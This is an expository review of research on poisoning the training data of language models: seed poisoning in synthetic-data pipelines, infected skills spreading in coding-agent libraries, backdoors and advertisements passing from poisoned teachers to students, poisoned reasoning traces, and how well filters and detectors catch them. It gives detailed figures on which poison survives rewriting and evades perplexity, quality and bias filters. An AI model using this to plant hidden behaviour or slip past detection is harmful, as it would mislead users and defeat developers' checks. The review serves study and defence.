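InstructLab, an open-source project based on the LAB method, also shows how outsiders can supply seeds. Anyone could propose additions to its public collection of examples, which the project has since archived. Its review guide, *Triaging contributions*, describes two rounds of human checks. One team checked that each proposal was relevant and complete, with at least five examples for a new skill, and a second team had to approve it before it was added. Human reviewers might notice a motive that an automatic filter would miss, and they can read a few examples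 much more easily than 50,000 generated tasks.

Many developers now start from existing data or web pages. *From Real to Synthetic* (2025) describes WizardLM, which has a model rewrite existing instructions into more complicated ones, and Humpback, which works backwards from web documents to instructions they could answer. For *Neurograf v1* (2026), a family of Romanian language models, the developers examined about 500,000 candidate seeds from Romanian web pages. They wanted subjects that occur on the Romanian web and did not aim for verified facts. A model expanded the seeds into instructions, and some of the resulting tasks referred directly to a passage. With so many seeds, each has a tiny fraction of the influence of a Self-Instruct seed. But anyone who publishes a web page could supply one, and there are too many for people to read them all.

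*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* measured how often poisoned text survives when a model rewrites it. The researchers planted text in several hundred web documents and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3% of the documents, while random characters and word-for-word repetitions of a question survived in only about 1%. Fluent poison is therefore much more likely to survive than strange-looking strings. But a paraphrase is meant to preserve what a document says, while a generator that uses the document as a seed writes a new task and may leave the claim out.

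Some methods need no seed tasks. *Magpie* (2024) gives an instruction-tuned model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and the model writes a message that a user might send. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes its own prompts by playing different characters. An attacker has no seeds to poison in either case, though any slant in the model could still affect the data.

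### The closest experiment

Researchers have mostly studied other ways of poisoning instructions. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) divides the research into work on triggers and work on how backdoors carry over between languages and tasks. A bad seed also differs from Yan and colleagues' guideline, because the seed appears in few of the prompts and comes with no request to follow it.

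The closest measurement comes from coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks on their own. In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested agents that write small reusable programs, called skills, and store them in a library. For each task, the agent receives the five skills whose descriptions best match it, reads them and writes a new one. The library is like Self-Instruct's task pool, and the five skills are like the examples in a prompt.

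The researchers added eight harmful skills to a library of 232 ordinary ones and gave six models 153 tasks each. Depending on the model, the agent copied planted code into a new skill in 20.3% to 41.8% of the tasks. The researchers had designed the planted skills to encourage copying. DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied the code in 41.8% of tasks with this design and still did so in 11.1% without it.

The planted skills made up about 3% of the library, but at least one was among the five retrieved skills for 78.4% of the tasks. If the program had picked five skills at random, as Self-Instruct picks its examples, about 16% of the tasks would have gotten a planted skill. Part of the attack's success therefore came from matching skills to tasks, which Self-Instruct doesn't do.

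Wu, Shi and colleagues then ran the agents for five more rounds, replacing half of the library after each round with skills that the agent had just written. In one version, they removed the eight planted skills after the first round to see whether the copies could keep spreading. The results differed greatly between models:

- With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the copying rate rose to 68%.
- With Gemma 4, it rose by about five percentage points, to 29.4%, and with Devstral it held steady.
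- With GPT-OSS-120B, it declined slowly.
- With DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M2.7, it returned to its baseline at once.

To explain this, the researchers treat each infected skill like a person with a contagious disease. The average number of new infected skills that it produces in a round is

$$\rho = c \cdot q \cdot \phi$$

Here *q* is how often the agent retrieves the skill in later tasks, *c* is the chance that it copies the planted code after retrieving the skill, and *φ* is the share of new skills that remain in the library. The infection can sustain itself if *ρ* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied the code readily, but its skills were so specific that it never retrieved them in later tasks. Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma 4 wrote general-purpose skills that kept turning up in about 65% of tasks. The formula wrongly predicted that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's infection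 would persist, perhaps because it doesn't account for similar copies crowding one another out of the search results.

Self-Instruct never removes a seed, so the closer match is the version of the experiment that kept the planted skills in the library. In that version, the rate for Qwen3-Coder-Next rose from 34.6% to 66.7% over five rounds, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's levelled off at about 53%. The other four models stayed near their starting rates. So the copies often added little to the direct influence of the planted skills, even when those skills were never removed.

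Several features of Self-Instruct should slow the spread further. At least six of the eight examples in each prompt are seeds, so with one bad seed, most of the examples are clean. Each generated task also appears less often as the pool grows, and the 0.7 limit rejects instructions that closely repeat an earlier one. But the program picks examples at random, so a copy doesn't have to suit a particular task to appear again. It's also unclear how far a result about copied blocks of code applies to a slant or a brand name in ordinary text.

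### Models trained on their own output

Researchers have also studied self-consuming training loops, in which each new model learns from data that earlier models generated. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) trained a very small model, with about 10.6 million parameters, on 10,000 true logical expressions such as "not ( True and False )". They had it write 10,000 more, trained a new model from scratch on the results, and repeated this for 50 generations.

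The share of correct expressions dropped by around 20% in the first generated set, then recovered, and from the sixth generation every expression was true. But the expressions also became more alike, and by the 39th generation the variety had disappeared. When Briesch and colleagues kept the older data and added some fresh examples in each generation, variety still declined, but more slowly.

A loop that reuses its own output tends to lose rare traits. A trait planted in a few examples would probably vanish, although it could take over if it became common by chance. Self-Instruct counters this loss of variety by continuing to show the original seeds and rejecting instructions that are too similar to existing ones. These safeguards could also preserve a rare flaw, because the seed that carries it stays in use.

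*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) compares these loops to the way a language changes as each generation learns it from the last. It cites a 2024 proof that repeated self-training steadily amplifies a model's existing biases, provided that the model learns from examples in its prompt roughly as Bayesian statistics prescribes. If so, a flaw should grow with each generation if it matches the model's existing biases and fade otherwise. Wang and colleagues similarly worried that Self-Instruct might amplify stereotypes that GPT-3 already had. The proof doesn't fully apply to Self-Instruct, because it concerns chains in which each learner sees only the previous one's output, while every Self-Instruct prompt includes original seeds.

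An attacker would have more influence over a loop if they could help choose which outputs the next model learns from. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) analyses loops in which users pick their favourite outputs and some of the users are malicious. If the malicious users' preferences broadly agree with everyone else's, the model continues to improve by the honest users' standards. If the preferences conflict, the model may stop improving or get worse, and mixing in real data doesn't guarantee protection. Self-Instruct's filters select for novelty and format rather than user preference, so they give a planted flaw no comparable advantage.

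These loops retrain the model in every generation, while Self-Instruct uses one unchanged model for the whole dataset. A developer could create a loop by training a model on that dataset and using it to write the next one. For the flaw to spread, the new model would have to learn it and reproduce it in its answers. Liang and colleagues found that this rarely happens with ordinary poisoned data.

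## Does the poison pass to models trained on a poisoned model's output?

Poison can pass from a teacher to a student, but usually only if the developer's questions to the teacher trigger the planted behaviour often enough. Two studies from 2025 got opposite results, largely for this reason. Liang and colleagues asked poisoned models general questions and found very little poison in the answers. Chaudhari and colleagues asked the same kind of questions as the poisoned ones, and their students showed the behaviour at least as often as the teachers did. Later work has followed a planted trait through a chain of ten models.

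### Poisoned teachers with mostly clean answers

Liang and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 on 5,000 examples, 2% of them poisoned. They tried three kinds of poison: a slant on Donald Trump, a claim that the mathematical constant *e* is 3.14 (it is about 2.72), and a claim that OpenAI is the best technology company. They then had each model answer different questions from the same public dataset and measured the infection rate, which is the share of answers that contained the planted content. Another 15 tests used the Alpaca data and paired each of five published backdoor attacks with each of three planted behaviours: answering harmful requests, giving negative replies and refusing.

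In 13 of the 15 tests of backdoored models, the attack succeeded more than 84% of the time when the trigger was present. But the models' answers to ordinary questions rarely contained poison. Liang and colleagues write that the infection rate stayed below 0.1%, but their tables show a higher rate in nine of 21 cases, up to 0.45% for the backdoors and 1.10% for the false value of *e*. Even 1.10% is about half of the 2% in the teacher's own training data, so the poison became rarer in every case.

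To explain this, Liang and colleagues searched more than 4.3 million questions in three public datasets for the poisoned subjects. In four comparisons, the share of relevant questions was 0.09%, 0.23%, 0.24% and 0.00%. A model that has learned to disparage Trump won't do so when someone asks for a recipe. They argue that even a much higher poison rate in the teacher's data, such as 40%, wouldn't help the attacker, because the attacker still can't control what the second developer asks.

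But the overlap in subjects can't explain every case. The 0.00% appears to belong to the reasoning dataset used in the tests with *e*, which had the highest infection rate. Perhaps the constant came up in calculations whose questions didn't mention it. A search for relevant questions can therefore underestimate how often a model will use a planted claim.

### An advertisement that reached the student

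Chaudhari and colleagues used Google's Gemma2-9B as the teacher and the smaller Gemma2-2B as the student. The teacher trained on 500 examples from each of 20 tasks, or 10,000 in all. It then answered 500 questions from each of ten other tasks, and the student trained on these 5,000 answers. The poison was an advertisement for Gibble, the fictional company in the earlier broken-glass example.

In the targeted attack, 25 poisoned examples all came from one of the student's tasks, summarizing product reviews. In the untargeted attack, 50 poisoned examples came from across the student's tasks. The table shows how often each model's answers contained the advertisement, with the spread over three runs:

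| Test questions | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted attack: the target task | 69.4% (± 9.8) | 76.9% (± 7.2) |
| Untargeted attack: the student's ten tasks | 69.2% (± 5.2) | 73.6% (± 4.0) |
| Untargeted attack: tasks neither model had trained on | 5.6% (± 2.8) | 33.4% (± 6.1) |

Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the student amplifies the teacher's bias. The evidence is clear only for the unseen tasks, where the rate rose sixfold and the teacher's and student's ranges are far apart. On the target task, the ranges overlap (59.6% to 79.2% for the teacher and 69.7% to 84.1% for the student), so these three runs don't establish that the student was more biased.

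Their other experiments do point in the same direction. The student scored higher than its teacher on the target task in all eight further tests, which used other models or other planted behaviours:

| Planted behaviour | Teacher and student | Teacher's rate | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibble advertisement | Qwen2-14B, Qwen2-7B | 93.2% | 95.6% |
| Gibble advertisement | Qwen2-14B, Gemma2-2B | 93.2% | 97.2% |
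| Gibble advertisement | Gemma2-9B, Qwen2-7B | 55.6% | 74.6% |
| Phishing link | Gemma2-9B, Qwen2-7B | 82.8% | 92.2% |
| Children's poems always set in the United States | Gemma2-9B, Qwen2-7B | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Meat dishes suggested in recipe summaries | Gemma2-9B, Qwen2-7B | 46.8% | 72.4% |
| Predictable passwords in generated code | Gemma2-9B, Qwen2-7B | 75.8% | 88.5% |
| Unverified software library in generated code | Gemma2-9B, Qwen2-7B | 58.0% | 77.0% |

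These figures don't include spreads, and two of the tests share a teacher, but a small amplification on the target task is still more likely than none. The behaviour passed between Google's models and Alibaba's, so the transfer doesn't depend on the teacher and student starting from the same model. The last five tests used full fine-tuning, which rules out LoRA as the cause.

The targeted advertisement appeared only in the task it targeted. Neither model mentioned Gibble in unrelated tasks or in ten related ones, such as summarizing film reviews or judging whether a product review was positive. A developer who tested the student on film reviews would therefore not have seen the advertisement.

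The student's training data may explain the jump on unseen tasks. Only 0.5% of the teacher's training examples contained the advertisement. If the teacher advertised in 69.2% of the answers it wrote for the student, about 3,460 of the student's 5,000 examples contained it. Those examples covered ten different tasks and had little in common apart from Gibble, so the student may well have learned to end any answer with a plug for the company. Chaudhari and colleagues also expect the variety of tasks to help the student generalize. A student with no earlier instruction tuning advertised in 50.6% of answers on unseen tasks, compared with 36.6% for a student that had been instruction-tuned before.

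With 75 poisoned examples instead of 50, the untargeted rate rose to about 80% on the student's own tasks and 43.5% on unseen tasks.

The design also made the teacher easy to poison. None of the student's ten tasks were among the teacher's 20 clean ones, so the 25 poisoned reviews were apparently the teacher's only examples of the exact review-summary task. The poems in Sun and colleagues' experiments were likewise the only examples of their task. A teacher that had also trained on hundreds of honest review summaries would probably have advertised less, just as clean answers about Joe Biden weakened the slant in Yan and colleagues' tests.

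### Counting the poisoned answers a student receives

A simple calculation reconciles the two studies. Let *q* be the share of the developer's questions that call up the planted behaviour, *a* the rate at which the teacher shows it on those questions, and *b* the rate at which it shows it on all the others. The infection rate is then

$$\text{IR} = q\,a + (1 - q)\,b$$

In both studies the ordinary poison kept *b* close to zero, so nearly everything depended on *q*. The table applies the formula to the published settings, with 5,000 questions in each case:

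| Setting | *q* | *a* | Poisoned answers out of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A subject as rare as the rarest that Liang and colleagues found in measurable numbers | 0.09% | at most 100% | 5 at most |
| Chaudhari and colleagues, one task in ten | 10% | 69.4% | about 347 |
| Chaudhari and colleagues, all ten tasks | 100% | 69.2% | about 3,460 |

The last two rows assume that the teacher behaved the same way on the student's training questions as on the test questions. Even if that is only roughly true, the student in the one-task experiment received about 70 times as many poisoned answers as a general question set would have supplied on a rare subject. Those answers were all for a single task, where they outnumbered the clean answers by more than two to one.

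The difference in *q* comes from what each study assumes about the attacker. Chaudhari and colleagues let the attacker draw poisoned questions from the same source as the student's questions. This attacker needs to know what kind of task the student will learn, but not the exact questions. Liang and colleagues assume an attacker who can't influence the second developer's choice of questions.

Either assumption can be realistic. Someone building a general assistant asks the teacher about everything, so very few of the questions will concern any one politician or company. But companies often train small models for a single job. If a shop wants a model that summarizes its product reviews, every question it asks the teacher is about product reviews, and an attacker could guess that many shops will want such a model. Specialized students are therefore likely to be the most exposed to a narrow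 attack.

The same arithmetic suggests that Yan and colleagues' attack on Joe Biden would rarely pass to a student trained on a poisoned teacher's answers to a general question set. If the teacher answered Alpaca's seven instructions about Biden and slanted 44.5% of its answers, the student would receive about three slanted examples. Yan and colleagues needed 26 to make 26% of answers negative. For the marker line in Python code, Alpaca's 131 Python instructions would yield about 52 poisoned answers, but it took about 260 for the attack to have any effect. Nobody has tested these predictions, and a student with no clean answers on a subject might need fewer poisoned ones.

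*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) independently supports the overlap explanation. The team took six Llama-2 models with published backdoors that made them answer harmful requests, and trained a clean Llama-2 student from each on the Alpaca questions. Each student learned to match its teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than the finished text. Even so, the triggers made the students give harmful answers at most 5.7% of the time. The largest drop was from 93.3% in the teacher to 2.0% in the student.

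Some of the other teachers had weak backdoors to begin with. One gave harmful answers only 10.3% of the time with its trigger and 5.0% without it, so a low rate in its student is weak evidence that the poison doesn't pass. De Muri and colleagues' explanation, that the trigger words appeared in only about 1% of Alpaca's instructions, still fits all six cases. In a further experiment, more of the backdoor passed to the student when more of the training questions contained trigger words.

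### Planted behaviour that needs no particular subject

A low *q* protects the student only if *b* also stays low. Liang and colleagues also showed that an attacker can make poison appear in answers to unrelated questions. When they did this, infection rates were often above 50%, although the attack usually had a weaker effect in the teacher. The near-absence of ordinary poison from a teacher's output therefore depends on the attacks they started with, and developers can't count on it in general.

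AutoPoison's behaviour may spread more easily than theirs did, because it has no trigger. This is an inference, since no published study appears to have trained a student on an AutoPoison model's answers. If a model has learned to bring up McDonald's by default, almost any question can bring out the behaviour, so *q* is close to 1 and the infection rate is the rate at which the model names the brand in ordinary answers. In Li and colleagues' tests, an AutoPoison model did so 20% of the time. At that rate, about 1,000 of the answers to 5,000 ordinary questions would name the brand, and the student's data would have twice the highest poison rate that the AutoPoison researchers used.

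A student that imitated this data well would name the brand about as often as its teacher. The untargeted Gibble attack is the closest evidence for this, since it also worked across many tasks without a trigger word. However, AutoPoison took its poisoned questions from a general dataset, whereas Chaudhari and colleagues took theirs from the student's tasks. Their teacher advertised in only 5.6% of answers on tasks it had never seen poisoned. If an AutoPoison teacher were used on equally unfamiliar tasks, the share of poisoned answers the student receives might be far below 20%.

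Needless refusals should pass to a student model by the same route. Fewer may reach it, though, because the makers of some public datasets already filter out refusals but don't usually filter out restaurant names.

### Poison in written reasoning

Many teacher models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers train student models on both the reasoning and the answers, as the Olmo team did. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reasoning alone could poison a student. They altered the reasoning in ten of 1,000 training examples, all ten of them chemistry problems, and left every question and final answer unchanged. They then trained Qwen2.5-14B on the set and tested it on 100 questions from a task that did not appear in the training questions. The task was sometimes within chemistry and sometimes far from it.

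| Planted behaviour | Subject of the test questions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend a fictional textbook | Study materials for chemistry | 79.0% |
| Recommend a certain VPN, a service that hides internet traffic | Online privacy | 69.0% |
| Give a false account of aromaticity, a concept in chemistry | Chemistry | 43.0% |
| Claim that VPNs make users completely anonymous | Online privacy | 22.0% |

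In a separate test on programming, they altered 200 of 20,000 examples. The trained model then used an unverified software library in 98% of its programs for collecting data from websites, although no training question had asked for such a program.

The experiment shows that a model can learn from a passage in its reasoning and apply the lesson to questions of a quite different kind. The results don't mean that chemistry reasoning by itself taught the model about VPNs, because the altered reasoning mentioned the product and its uses, even though the questions and answers didn't. Advertising was easier to plant than false ideas. The researchers think this is because the false ideas had to compete with correct information that the model had learned in pre-training.

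A developer might welcome the poisoned set because training on it made the model better at reasoning. In the VPN advertising test, the model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 78.0% to 88.2%, and its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 39.4% to 51.0%. These gains are measured against the model before any training on reasoning, so they come from good reasoning data in general and not from the poison, but the developer would still see them.

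Further training on other data weakened the behaviour only slightly. After three more passes over a clean set of the same size, the success rate went from 81% to 80%. In a smaller model with 3 billion parameters, training on preferences between good and bad mathematical reasoning lowered the success rate from 60% to 51%, but it also lowered the model's MATH-500 score from 63.8% to 51.2%.

*Thought-Transfer* tests only the model trained on the poisoned examples, not a student trained on that model's output. Its results still make *q* harder to calculate. Poisoned chemistry problems affected the model's advice about privacy, so even a developer who knew exactly which questions the teacher had trained on couldn't tell which questions would bring out the planted behaviour.

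The chemistry behaviours appeared in none of the poisoned model's answers on subjects outside the target, so a student trained on general questions might receive little poison. But the test covered only final answers. A student that also trains on the poisoned model's reasoning could pick up mentions of the behaviours that don't appear in the answers, and nobody appears to have measured how common these are.

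### More than one step

Most of these studies test only the first student model. In practice, that student may become a teacher, as happens when one company publishes a synthetic dataset and another company trains a model on it and uses that model to generate the next dataset.

Liang and colleagues trained five generations of models, the first on the original poisoned data and each later one on the answers of the model before it. Ordinary poison faded sharply after the first generation, as the low infection rates would suggest. The version that appears under unrelated questions held steady across all five generations and sometimes grew stronger. These results appear only in a plot.

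Nobody appears to have tested whether the Gibble advertisement spreads beyond the first student model. If each new student were asked about the same tasks and advertised at least as often as its teacher, the advertisement would persist indefinitely. Changing the tasks could end it, because advertising rates were much lower on unfamiliar tasks, though the first student's rate of 33.4% would still give a second student plenty of examples to learn from.

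The longest chain of models so far involves a trait that never appears in the training data. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built on subliminal learning, the finding that a teacher model with a preference for owls can pass it to a student model through lists of numbers. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls, then had each copy continue 30,000 number sequences. A filter discarded every reply that contained anything but digits, spaces and punctuation. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining replies, had it generate the numbers for the next copy, and continued this way for ten generations.

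When asked to choose an animal, the first teachers mentioned owls every time. Their students did so in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation did in 21.1%. The original model never mentioned them in 300 attempts. After the first drop, the rate fell by an average of about a tenth of its value per generation.

These figures describe three chains. Vo and colleagues chose the first teachers in two of them because most of those teachers' output passed the filter. In a fourth chain, the teacher answered mostly in words, so the filter left very little to train on and the trait disappeared. Vo and colleagues also cite an experiment by Roe and colleagues (2026) on seven traits visible in the text. Over repeated rounds of training, the traits mostly weakened or held steady, and in the rare runs where one grew stronger, the model's writing got worse.

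Subliminal learning limits what a developer can conclude from an infection rate. The number lists had an infection rate of zero, yet the students changed. The original effect is fragile, since it generally requires a teacher and student built on the same or closely matched models, and one study that Vo and colleagues cite found that it vanished under full fine-tuning. But in *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that a planted fondness for a subject could pass to students from other model families through ordinary instruction data, even after they had removed every open reference to the subject.

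A student can also have a trait that doesn't show in its output. Qwen's models normally receive a short default instruction before the user's message, and Vo and colleagues had used it throughout training. When they removed it, the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls entirely, but their internal activity still differed from the original model's in the direction associated with the owl preference on every test question. The researchers also measured the difference between a tenth-generation student's activity and the original model's with the default instruction in place. When they added that difference to the original model's activity, the model began to mention owls, even without the instruction.

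## What finds or removes the poison?

Grading training examples with a language model can remove fluent poison when the poison makes the answers noticeably worse. In tests by Yan and colleagues, a quality filter removed about 97% of the examples that disparaged Joe Biden, but did no better than random deletion on examples that praised him. Filters that look for odd or offensive text caught little, because fluent poison is usually neither. Regenerating every answer with a trusted model should remove poisoned answers completely, but the developer then depends on that model being clean.

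*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, sorts defences by when they act. Before training, a developer can remove suspicious examples. During training, they can rely on the most trustworthy examples or limit what the model learns from the rest. After training, they can check the model for signs of poison or try to repair it. Most tests on fluent poison concern the data before training, when finding the poison also avoids having to train the model twice.

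### Grading the quality of examples

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* leaves the design of a filter to future work. However, GPT-4's grades for the oracle's answers, mentioned earlier, give some idea of what a quality filter would catch. The AutoPoison researchers also had GPT-3.5-turbo grade these answers. These are the averages out of 10, with standard deviations:

| Answers | GPT-4 as judge | GPT-3.5-turbo as judge |
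|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8.07 (± 3.09) | 8.93 (± 1.92) |
| With brand mentions | 7.95 (± 2.59) | 8.29 (± 1.99) |
| Refusals | 4.36 (± 3.31) | 6.71 (± 2.79) |

With either judge, refusals averaged more than one standard deviation below the clean answers. But GPT-4 gave answers with brand mentions almost the same grades as clean answers, and GPT-3.5-turbo graded them only a third of a standard deviation lower. A cut-off strict enough to remove most of the brand mentions would probably remove most of the clean answers too.

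Yan and colleagues tested AlpaGasus, a filtering method in which ChatGPT grades every training example and the developer discards those below a threshold. They expected slanted answers to get low grades, because each one responds to a request that the published question no longer contains. They used the method's grading prompt and threshold unchanged on the Alpaca data, with 520 poisoned examples (1%), and trained the 7-billion-parameter model on what remained.

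The filter kept about 9,200 of the 52,002 examples, discarding about 82% of the clean data. Deleting as many examples at random would have left about 92 of the 520 poisoned ones. The table shows how many poisoned examples the filter left, calculated from the published poison rates. It also shows how many points GPT-4 took off when text-davinci-003, the model that wrote the poison, slanted its answers to the test questions in the same way.

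| Planted slant | Loss of quality, in points out of 10 | Poisoned examples left | Poison rate after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative about OpenAI | 2.4 | 3 | 0.03% |
| Negative about Joe Biden | 2.1 | 14 | 0.15% |
| Positive about OpenAI | 1.1 | 12 | 0.13% |
| Negative about abortion | 0.8 | 64 | 0.70% |
| Positive about abortion | 0.6 | 83 | 0.90% |
| Positive about Joe Biden | 0.6 | 106 | 1.14% |

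The filter worked best where the slant lowered the quality of the answers most. It removed at least 97% of the criticism of OpenAI and Biden, and all but about six examples of the marker line in Python code. With praise of Biden, it left slightly more poison than random deletion would have, so the poison rate rose. Clean Alpaca's answers about Biden were already mostly positive, so the grader may have scored extra praise like a normal answer.

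The trained models mostly followed the same pattern. Filtering reduced the planted behaviour to roughly the clean model's level for criticism of Biden, both slants on OpenAI and the marker line. It also weakened praise of Biden and both slants on abortion, but was less effective there.

Surprisingly, the praise weakened even though its share of the data had gone up. The number of poisoned examples may have mattered more than their share, or the ones that passed the filter may have been the mildest. Either explanation would also fit the result for criticism of Biden. The 14 critical examples left after filtering had little effect, while 26 unfiltered ones in the full dataset had made 26% of the answers negative.

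Losing clean data may be acceptable for Alpaca, because AlpaGasus is based on the idea that a model learns more from fewer, better examples. Developers whose data is already high-quality would have less reason to discard most of it.

Filters for pre-training data can be just as indiscriminate. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* simulated planted comments on web pages and ran the pages through the filters of Dolma 3, an open dataset. The filters check features such as length, repetition, language and quality. Only 5.5% of the pages with planted comments and 7.2% of those with natural comments passed, which was not a significant difference.

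### Looking for bias

A grader might do better if a developer asked it about bias instead of quality. Chaudhari and colleagues tried this with an instruction-tuned Qwen2 model with 32 billion parameters. A real developer wouldn't know to look for advertisements for Gibble, so the researchers' instructions to the grader covered a wide range of biases. The grader scored each example from 1 (minimal bias) to 10 (extreme bias).

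The poisoned summaries of product reviews got low scores, but the distribution of those scores was indistinguishable from that of clean examples from five other tasks, such as summarizing news and writing stories from facts. A developer who sorted a mixed dataset by score would therefore not have found the poison. The test doesn't show whether the grader could tell a poisoned summary from a clean summary of the same review. More capable graders might do better, but they would still have to recognize that a shopping tip doesn't belong in a summary.

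Chaudhari and colleagues also ran three established bias detectors on the poisoned answers and on clean answers to the same questions. A toxicity classifier flagged none of them. HONEST, which detects hurtful words, gave nearly identical scores of 0.008 for the poisoned answers and 0.006 for the clean ones. These results are unsurprising because an advertisement is neither toxic nor hurtful.

The third detector, Regard, measures how positively or negatively a text describes people. It did register a difference, rating 61.4% of the clean answers as negative, compared with 32.9% of the poisoned ones. Perhaps angry reviews lead to negative summaries, and the advertisement at the end of a poisoned answer adds something pleasant. A developer who discarded negative answers would lose more clean examples than poisoned ones. The difference would help only someone who already had clean answers to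 the same questions.

Chaudhari and colleagues propose giving the grader separate rules for each task. The rules for review summaries could forbid suggestions of other products, and the rules for code could require libraries from an approved list. The grader would send any example that breaks the rules for its task to a human reviewer. They haven't tested this system, and they acknowledge that a determined attacker might get around it.

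Applied correctly, those two rules would catch the Gibble advertisement and the unverified library from their own experiments. Other behaviours would be harder to write rules for. For example, a children's poem set in Texas is fine on its own. The bias shows only when nearly every poem is set in the United States, so a grader that reads one example at a time would miss it. Open-ended chat also has no list of things an answer may not mention.

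### Looking for unlikely text

Perplexity filters discard text that is hard for a language model to predict. They can catch random characters or a misplaced phrase, but fluent poison is usually easy to predict. Chaudhari and colleagues measured an average perplexity of 7.8 for their poisoned answers and 14.1 for the clean answers in the training set, so a filter based on these scores would have removed clean answers first. Some of the gap may come from differences between tasks, since the poisoned answers were all written for particular tasks and the clean ones covered others.

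AutoPoison's refusals would probably pass such a filter too. Its brand mentions had somewhat higher perplexity than clean answers, but *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* gives only averages, so it isn't clear how many a filter could separate from clean answers.

An average over a whole answer can hide a short, odd passage. Liang and colleagues therefore designed a test that slides a small window along the text and averages the perplexity of the tokens inside it. For a window of *w* tokens that starts at position *i*, the score is

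$$\bar{P}_i = \frac{1}{w} \sum_{j=0}^{w-1} \mathrm{PPL}_{i+j}$$

The test flags an example if this average exceeds a fixed threshold anywhere in the text. Liang and colleagues tried it on answers into which they had inserted a planted passage. In some the passage was at a random place, and in others it fitted more smoothly into the text around it. The table shows the share of each kind that the test caught, and the share of clean examples that it flagged by mistake:

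| Window | Clean examples flagged | Random insertions caught | Smoother insertions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 13.6% | 87.2% | 29.2% to 49.2% |
| 5 tokens | 14.0% | 72.4% | 27.6% to 42.8% |
| 7 tokens | 4.8% | 40.8% | 10.0% to 19.6% |

With the smallest window, the test classified 86.8% of examples correctly when the insertions were random, but half of the examples in that test set were poisoned. Real datasets would contain far less poison, so false alarms would be a much bigger problem. In a dataset of 5,000 examples with 2% poison, the same test would catch about 87 of the 100 poisoned examples but also flag about 666 clean ones. With the smoother insertions that were hardest to detect, it would catch only 29 poisoned examples and still flag about 666 clean ones.

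Discarding 15% of a dataset to remove most of the crude poison might be worthwhile, especially if the data is cheap to replace. Reading the 750 flagged examples by hand is also practical, but a dataset with millions of examples would have too many flagged to read.

The test would probably be less useful against AutoPoison. It checks for a sudden change where someone has inserted a passage into an existing answer, but AutoPoison's oracle writes the whole answer at once, so there may be no such change.

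Some tools look for machine-written text in general. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) scores a whole collection of texts on the variety of its vocabulary, its share of rare word sequences and how closely several language models agree about its predictability. It then measures how far the collection is from a sample of text that predates widespread AI writing. The method assumes that nobody is attacking the data and isn't meant to find poison. It would work poorly as a poison detector for instruction-tuning data, because models now write most of the clean answers too.

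### Rewriting or replacing the answers

A developer could have a model paraphrase every answer instead of searching for the poisoned ones. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, 65.3% of fluent claims survived paraphrasing. An advertisement or a slant resembles these claims, so it would probably survive about as often.

Paraphrasing removed triggers far more often than harmful answers. The researchers also planted examples that paired an unusual trigger string with a harmful answer. The trigger survived in only 6.7% of documents, but the harmful answer survived in 70.0%. Rewriting would therefore often remove the trigger but leave the harmful answer. A model trained on the rewritten data might misbehave without any trigger, which would make the problem easier to notice in ordinary tests.

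Replacing the answers is more thorough. If a trusted model sees only the instruction and writes a new answer, nothing from the old answer can carry over. Yan and colleagues considered this defence but didn't test it, because changing the model could greatly alter the data's quality.

A developer who replaced the poisoned answers with ordinary answers to the same questions would have the same training data as the comparison model, so that model shows what to expect. It was negative about each subject roughly as often as clean Alpaca, and it never produced the marker line in Python code. In this case, the new answers came from the model that had written the rest of Alpaca's data, so the quality of the data didn't change either.

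Replacing the dataset's answers with new ones from a model has its own limits. A poisoned model could slant every new answer, so the developer has to trust that model more than the dataset. New answers also don't help if the poison is in the instructions, as it was in Xu and colleagues' experiments. And a developer who bought the data for its human-written answers would lose them.

Using a clean model to answer a small sample of the instructions again, then comparing the new answers with the originals, could be a way to check a dataset with little compute. If 1% of the answers in a dataset mention a brand at an attacker's request, a random sample of 1,000 should contain about ten such mentions, and the clean model's answers should contain hardly any. The comparison could also reveal a large difference in refusals, though a newer model might refuse less for other reasons. It would probably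 miss poison that covers a single subject, because few of the sampled instructions would be about that subject.

### Checks on where the data comes from

AutoPoison hides the attack by deleting the adversarial context, so a record of the full prompt behind each answer would expose it. Publishers could release these prompts with the data, along with the name and version of the model that wrote the answers. A dishonest publisher could record a false prompt, but a developer could check for this by sending some of the recorded prompts to the named model and comparing the new answers with the published ones. No experiment described here has measured how well this would work.

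*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* recommends trusted data sources and careful inspection, but it also argues that AutoPoison's examples would be hard to detect by hand. The paper supports this claim with text-quality scores rather than a test of human reviewers. A reviewer who read one answer about a McDonald's-themed party might well see nothing wrong, but one who read hundreds of answers would be more likely to notice how often McDonald's came up. Counting names could reveal the same pattern in a dataset too large to read.

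Human reviewers of seed tasks, such as those at InstructLab, could catch a planted seed that automatic filters miss, but no published test appears to measure how often they do.

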